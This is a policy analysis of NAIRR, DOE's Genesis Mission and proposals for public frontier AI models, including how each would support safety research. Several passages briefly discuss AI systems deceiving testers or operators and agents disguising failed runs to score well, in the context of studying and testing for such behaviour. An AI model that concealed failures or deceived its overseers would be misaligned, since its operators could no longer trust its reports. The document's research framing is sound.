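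Argonne's next steps, including the business model, were still undecided in summer 2026. The laboratory issued a request for information on "Opportunities and Business Models" for AI supercomputing, asking about the infrastructure it would need and about use, co-funding and partnerships. One reply came from the Coalition for Academic Scientific Computation (CASC), which represents 112 research computing organisations at universities and other institutions. CASC (2026) called the planned facility the Genesis Mission Supercomputing Center of Innovation and worried that only institutions with enough staff and money would be able to use it.

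CASC asked Argonne to keep an affordable tier for academic researchers and students, including those outside the biggest research universities. It also wanted smaller institutions to be able to reserve time as a group through regional hubs, instead of each negotiating its own agreement. Its other requests included letting researchers log in with their university accounts and giving beginners a simple environment for their first jobs.

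CASC's members run many of the services it wants Argonne to use, so they would benefit if the laboratory agreed, but the concern is still reasonable. DOE can give all the time on a machine it owns outright to the proposals reviewers rate highest, whereas a company that has paid for part of a machine will probably want to use or sell some of the time. A university group without a computing budget would then depend on the share DOE had negotiated and on how DOE divided that share among its own missions and outside users.

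The arrangement has a clear advantage in speed, since companies that already have chips on order can install them much sooner than DOE can through its four-year purchasing cycle. And if Congress will not pay for seven new machines, they may not get built unless they are shared.

According to McKenzie, Gil and the Stanford physicist Kathryn Moler wrote in *Science* the day after the launch that AI-assisted research should produce verifiable results, with data, methods and code open to public scrutiny. They also called for joint public and private investment in computing. Some of the platform's data will be proprietary, so DOE can have both openness and joint investment only if its contracts with companies protect publication.

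### NAIRR after the pilot

The NAIRR pilot ran past its planned two years. By early 2026 it had supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, with 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*. The projects included a system at the University of California San Diego that plans radiation treatment for cervical cancer, and a set of simulated knots that Cornell researchers used to test how well AI reasons about physical objects. By September the pilot had served about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states. That is a respectable number for a programme that started without its own appropriation, but the task force had hoped to serve 150,000 researchers and students.

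On September 1, 2026, the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that NSF had chosen it to run a permanent NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The award is worth $35 million over five years (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). The center will build a single national portal, train and support users, coordinate the organisations that supply computing and data, and decide with NSF which parts of the pilot to keep.

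This is close to the operating entity the task force recommended, but its average budget of $7 million a year is about a tenth of what the task force planned. It is also less independent of hardware suppliers than the task force wanted. The San Diego and Texas centers both run large computing systems, and the head of the Texas center expects NSF's new flagship computing facility, which his center leads, to supply machines for NAIRR users. Their experience is useful, but NSF will need to make sure the operator treats other suppliers fairly.

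NSF has also offered about $100 million for up to 10 State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs. Each hub is a group of universities, state and local governments, companies and donors that pool resources to build and run computers for researchers and students in the region. NSF will pay for coordination, technical staff, teacher training and course materials, while the partners provide most of the computing. The federal share, about $10 million per hub, would cover only a small part of the cost of a large AI system.

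Kratsios said pooling would allow computing on a scale that "no federal program" could achieve alone. He may be right where a state has rich universities or a willing donor, but a region without them will find it harder to assemble a hub. NSF plans up to 10 awards, with only one per state or region. The programme could therefore leave some of the places with the least computing no better off, unless the hubs share with outsiders through NAIRR, which NSF encourages.

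A third set of awards, worth $83 million, pays for data systems. One project, led by the Morgridge Institute for Research in Wisconsin, will connect data repositories and computing resources, including NAIRR, according to an NSF announcement quoted by CHTC, a computing center at the University of Wisconsin. The awards for data systems, the operations center and the hubs total $218 million, about half of what the task force wanted NAIRR to receive in one year. The total excludes both NSF's spending on its own supercomputers and the resources that companies and other agencies donate.

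NSF's overall budget is a bigger risk to NAIRR than any of these individual sums. Congress gave the agency $8.75 billion for 2026, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) asked for $3.96 billion in ordinary annual funding, including $655 million for AI. House lawmakers offered $7 billion, still a 20 percent cut, according to the newsletter *APPROPRIATIONS UPDATE*. AI is one of NSF's two top priorities, so NAIRR might do better than most programmes. But researchers who lose the grants that pay their students will have little use for free computing.

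NAIRR still lacks a law of its own. Its supporters reintroduced the CREATE AI Act in 2025 and 2026, but Congress had not passed it by early December 2026. The bill will expire unless it passes before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. The missing law has not stopped NAIRR, because NSF has shown that it can set up an operations center and hubs under its general powers. But without a law, a future NSF director could shrink or close the programme without asking Congress to repeal anything.

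### How NSF and DOE divide the work

NSF and DOE have roughly kept to Tourassi's distinction between capacity and capability. NSF concentrates on giving many researchers and students access to computing, training and support for projects they choose themselves. DOE runs the platform and the largest machines, and uses them for problems the government has chosen.

The boundary has become less clear since the White House widened Genesis in July 2026. Other agencies are to use DOE's platform, and NSF contributes to at least four of the 18 challenges, including autonomous laboratories and models of living systems. NSF says the regional hubs support Genesis, and Ashley Atkins, the deputy director of the NAIRR Operations Center, told Bruch that the center was "specifically aligned" with the mission because it would give researchers access to data and computing. NAIRR could become the usual way for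 university scientists to get Genesis resources.

Some of the duplication that critics could have predicted in 2024 has appeared, mainly in data. Officials did not expect then that NAIRR would pay for creating datasets. By 2026 NSF was paying for national data systems that will connect to NAIRR, and it planned to create very large datasets for AI as part of its Genesis work. DOE was building its own shared system for data, computing and models. Having two systems makes sense if one has to protect classified or proprietary material and the other is open to students, but it would be wasteful if scientists had to prepare the same dataset twice. Common formats and logins therefore matter more here than which agency is in charge.

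Genesis and NAIRR show little sign so far of duplicating each other's work, partly because neither has received enough money to do its own job in full. The more immediate danger is that NAIRR becomes mainly a service for Genesis, leaving researchers whose questions do not fit a national challenge with fewer places to get computing time.

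## Proposals for public frontier models, and whether they would help safety research

Neither NAIRR nor the Genesis Mission aims to give the government a general-purpose frontier model, one at or near the highest capability yet reached. Some academics and advocates wanted more public ownership than either programme offers, partly because they thought it would make AI safer.

### Who would own the machines and train the models

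The idea behind NAIRR came from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which called for a "national research cloud" in a March 2020 letter signed by the leaders of 22 universities. The letter did not propose a government model. *Building a National AI Research Resource* (Ho, King and colleagues, 2021) proposed starting with credits for commercial clouds, which many researchers already knew how to use. Meanwhile, the government would test whether it could provide similar computing on its own machines, since owning hardware is cheaper than renting it if the hardware is in use nearly all the time.

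Academics would train whatever models they liked. Anyone whose university allowed them to lead research projects would get a basic amount of computing and could apply for more if they needed it. Ho and colleagues recommended studying demand to help set the basic amount. They expected the cloud to help outsiders audit large models for bias and privacy violations, but acknowledged that it would not end the concentration of power in the tech industry.

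AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021) told the NAIRR task force that the resource would make the concentration worse. They argued that only the big tech companies could supply enough computing in the near future, so the government would rent it from them and strengthen the firms it wanted to counterbalance. They urged the task force to drop shared infrastructure and instead fund scholarships and research on AI's social effects, including work in law, anthropology and history that needs little computing. AI Now's co-executive director, Sarah Myers West, was still sceptical after the pilot had begun, according to Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024).

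The prediction turned out to be too strong. NAIRR has reduced researchers' dependence on big companies, though it hasn't ended it. The pilot's first awards all used publicly supported machines, but the pilot soon added companies' clouds and models, and even the public machines depend on chips from a few suppliers.

Sitaraman and Pascal (2024), in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, wanted the government to go much further by owning and running data centres, training models on them, and hiring experts instead of relying on contractors. These systems would operate alongside private ones, which the government would regulate somewhat like utilities. Sitaraman and Pascal called the NAIRR pilot small and "not truly public". They argued that depending on a few dominant companies was itself a security risk, and that even a remote chance of an AI catastrophe meant the government should be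 at the cutting edge of safety research. They set aside the debate over open and closed models, but a closed government model would not help most outside safety researchers much.

Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, complained that papers like this one came from a government perspective and often relied on ideas six months out of date. He works in the industry and has an interest in the outcome, but his point about outdated ideas matters for a department that buys computers as slowly as DOE does.

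The advocacy group Public Knowledge fully supported FASST in its *Public Comment on Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI* (2024). It wanted DOE to lead public investment in everything from data and computers to finished applications, but did not suggest a size or a budget. It favoured publishing the weights of DOE's scientific models (the numbers a model learns in training) so that outsiders could inspect them. DOE would first red-team the models, meaning try to provoke harmful behaviour, and then release them in stages.

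Public Knowledge also expected FASST to produce officials who could check companies' models independently. Sitaraman and Pascal thought government experts who built AI systems would be better at judging what companies sell. This is a good argument for training some models in government, but not necessarily the largest ones, because a team could learn most of these skills on a model that costs a small fraction as much.

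### What FASST promised on safety

S. 4664, the Senate bill to authorize FASST, was unusually specific about safety. It defined alignment as research "that aims to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions", and would have given DOE three years to set up work on alignment, reliability and other safety problems. DOE would also have run a programme to evaluate and reduce AI risks, in consultation with the defence, homeland security, commerce and intelligence agencies.

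The bill required the programme to start with a list of risks. Several of those it named were forms of misuse, such as help with nuclear weapons or malware. Two others were an AI system's ability to deceive or work against its operator, and its ability to act with little human involvement in ways that conflict with human intentions. The version that the U.S. Senate energy committee reported in November 2024 added the risk that hackers might compromise a system's data.

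The bill was much less specific about resources. As introduced, it reserved money for research centres and for education, but none for alignment. It also required DOE to develop the science needed for "frontier AI", a term that covered models more capable than any that existed at the time. DOE would have had the same conflict of interest as the AI companies, which study the dangers of their models while trying to make them more powerful.

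### Three ways to help safety researchers

A government that wants more safety research can train a frontier model itself, give outside researchers computing, or secure access to models that companies have trained. These routes allow different kinds of work:

| Safety work | Government trains a frontier model | Outside researchers get computing | Government gets access to private models |
|---|---|---|---|
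| Studying training from the start | Yes, at full scale | Yes, on smaller models | Only if companies share training records |
| Examining a model's internals | Yes | Yes, on open-weight models | Only if companies share the weights |
| Testing before release | Only its own model | Rarely | Yes, on models the public will use |

To study how a model develops during training, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals. If the finished model deceives its testers, researchers can go back through the checkpoints to find when it began to do so. If they also have the training data, they can remove a suspect part, retrain the model and see whether the deception disappears. Retraining a frontier model would be extremely expensive, so researchers would probably run most of these experiments on smaller models even if the government had a large one.

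Researchers examine a model's internals by measuring the activity inside it as it processes text, then altering that activity to see how the output changes. They can do this with any open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) if they have enough computing power to run it.

Testing before release requires access to the model a company is about to sell. Tests on a government model would reveal little about whether OpenAI's next model could help someone build a weapon.

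The federal government already has a way to get that access. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, and OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Lawfare analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice.

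Thirty days is long enough to run tests that officials have prepared in advance, but probably too short to find out why a model behaves as it does. The framework also does little for academics. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about it, so outside researchers cannot judge how thorough the testing is.

DOE has separate agreements with several of the same companies. *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories. The agreements are meant to advance Genesis. They may make it easier for laboratory scientists to use the companies' models, but a scientist can use a model for chemistry without being able to see its weights or training data.

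### Genesis-Science-1

Genesis-Science-1, an open-weight model for scientific research, is the closest DOE has come to a public foundation model. DOE announced it in July 2026 with Arcee AI, an American company that develops open-weight models. Arcee AI says it has secured the computing and will handle the training (*Genesis-Science-1*, 2026). It describes a supporting role for the national laboratories, whose scientists will supply reviewed material (*Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research*, 2026). Another American company, Reflection AI, is to provide open-weight models to the laboratories, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026).

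Genesis-Science-1 would therefore be public in that anyone could use it, but a company would control its training. Sitaraman and Karun Parek's later survey of public AI in nine countries, as described in Vanderbilt Law School's *VPA Releases New Paper on the Global Rise of Public Artificial Intelligence*, separates "outsourced provision" from "public options". DOE's arrangement looks closer to outsourcing.

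The model is meant to act as an agent that carries out long computing jobs, such as updating old scientific code or managing a series of simulations. Arcee will train it in "workbenches" that recreate real projects, including their tools, logs and failed runs. According to the Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1*, the agent's tools will run in sandboxes (environments isolated from other systems), the software will record the agent's commands and code changes, and people will approve decisions involving safety, security, publication or the use of resources.

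DOE's list of planned releases includes the weights, a technical report and some public workbenches, but not checkpoints or the full training data. Safety researchers could examine the finished model's internals, but without the checkpoints and full training data they would find it hard to trace how a behaviour arose.

Safety groups might be able to get involved earlier. The Department of Energy (2026) opened its wider programme of open models to outside contributors in August, with new deadlines expected every three months. On the programme's website, the Department of Energy (2026) asks for tests and scoring rules as well as data, and promises selected contributors early access to evaluate the system. A safety group could, for example, offer a test of whether the agent conceals a failed simulation. The group would have to persuade reviewers that the test was a good scientific fit, which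 seems possible, since a model that hides failures is no use to scientists either.

### Whether a public frontier model would be worth it

The best reason for the government to train its own model is that researchers could have all its training data and checkpoints. How much this would add depends on what they can already download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on December 3. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

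Safety researchers with enough computing can already examine the internals of a very capable model. Another model of similar ability would not help them much if only its weights were published. They lack the training history of such a model, which DOE could provide without reaching the frontier. The non-profit Ai2, a NAIRR pilot partner, already publishes data and checkpoints for smaller models. Paying Ai2 or Arcee to do the same for a larger model would probably cost far less than the $2.4 billion a year in the original FASST bill.

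Raschka's comparison covers only models that the public can use, but some dangerous abilities may first appear in models that companies have not yet released. A government model would reveal those abilities sooner only if it were ahead of the whole industry, which is a reason to secure better access to private models.

Another reason to build a public model is independence from companies, which Genesis has not achieved. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the companies supporting DOE's consortium. A laboratory that relies on a company's free credits may hesitate to publish embarrassing findings about that company's models. Researchers using a government model would avoid that pressure but depend more on whichever administration is in office, which could cut their funding or restrict what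 they publish.

A public frontier model would also not stay at the frontier for long. Lockwood estimates that training even a model the size of Llama 3.1 on DOE's Frontier supercomputer would take at least as long as the gaps Raschka found. Open-weight models might well overtake the public model before safety researchers had studied it. An older model can still be useful for basic research on how deception develops, but that research gives little reason to pay for a frontier model.

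Training the model on classified data would limit the benefit further, because only people with security clearances could study the model and other scientists could not check their findings. DOE does have a special role in some classified tests. For instance, to judge whether a model can produce nuclear weapons information, testers need to know which answers are correct. DOE needs its own experts and access to companies' models for this work, but it does not need to train a competing model.

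A public frontier model could also add to an AI race. FASST's supporters, like Sitaraman and Pascal, presented public AI partly as a way to keep the United States ahead of China. If the government trained a model more capable than any company's, both China and American companies would have a reason to speed up. A model that trailed the frontier would have much less effect on the race and would be cheaper, but it would differ considerably from what S. 4664 described.

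Finally, safety findings from scientific models may not apply to general agents. A model that only predicts protein shapes, for example, has no operator to deceive. This objection was strong for FASST's more specialised models, but it is weaker for Genesis-Science-1, which will write code and use command-line tools over long tasks, much as commercial coding agents do. If it learned to disguise failed runs to score well, researchers would have good reason to look for the same behaviour in commercial agents. They would still need to test those agents separately, because companies train them on different tasks and data.

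### Safety research under NAIRR and Genesis

There is little evidence that public computing has helped safety research. The Department of Energy's announcement of the pilot's first awards does not list how much computing the projects on language model safety received, and it was published too early to report findings.

One project that NSF has described in more detail tests compressed language models. Developers compress a model by storing its weights less precisely or removing some of them, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. A compressed model may score almost as well as the original on standard questions, but it might give less consistent answers when a user rewords a question, or answer a harmful request that the original would refuse.

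In *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*, Bates reports that doctoral students at the University of Utah used DeltaAI, a system at the University of Illinois, to evaluate the accuracy, reliability, robustness and trustworthiness of compressed models. The obvious way to do this is to ask the original and compressed versions the same questions and compare the answers. The work grows quickly because each combination of model and compression method needs its own tests. Bates calls the project a first step and doesn't report its findings or how many computing hours it used.

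The project is still a good example of what NAIRR can do for safety. Small organisations are especially likely to use compressed models, and the students could test existing ones without training a large model.

Bates reports that David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, received 5,000 hours on the Lonestar system in Texas for a biology project. Even if each hour covered a machine with four GPUs, that would be 20,000 GPU-hours. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 16,000 GPUs for 54 days, or more than 20 million GPU-hours, so Baker's award was at most about a thousandth of that. A safety team with a similar award could test or adapt an existing model, or train a small one, but could not study frontier training from the start.

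Genesis has produced even less evidence. A Department of Energy fact sheet says the programme's models team is building open tools and benchmarks to test models for safety and scientific validity, but it reports no results from them. The programme's largest grants have gone to other work. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes 12 projects worth $159 million, at least nine of which apply AI to problems in science and engineering, such as designing enzymes and simulating a fusion device.

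One of the nine, led by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, will develop AI that runs particle accelerators autonomously. Its engineers will need to stop the system from damaging expensive equipment and may learn something useful about controlling agents. But none of the nine has AI safety as its main subject. Some of the smaller projects among the 297 that DOE counts across Genesis may deal with safety. Neither DOE's announcements nor NSF's account of the pilot reports a safety finding that came from public computing.
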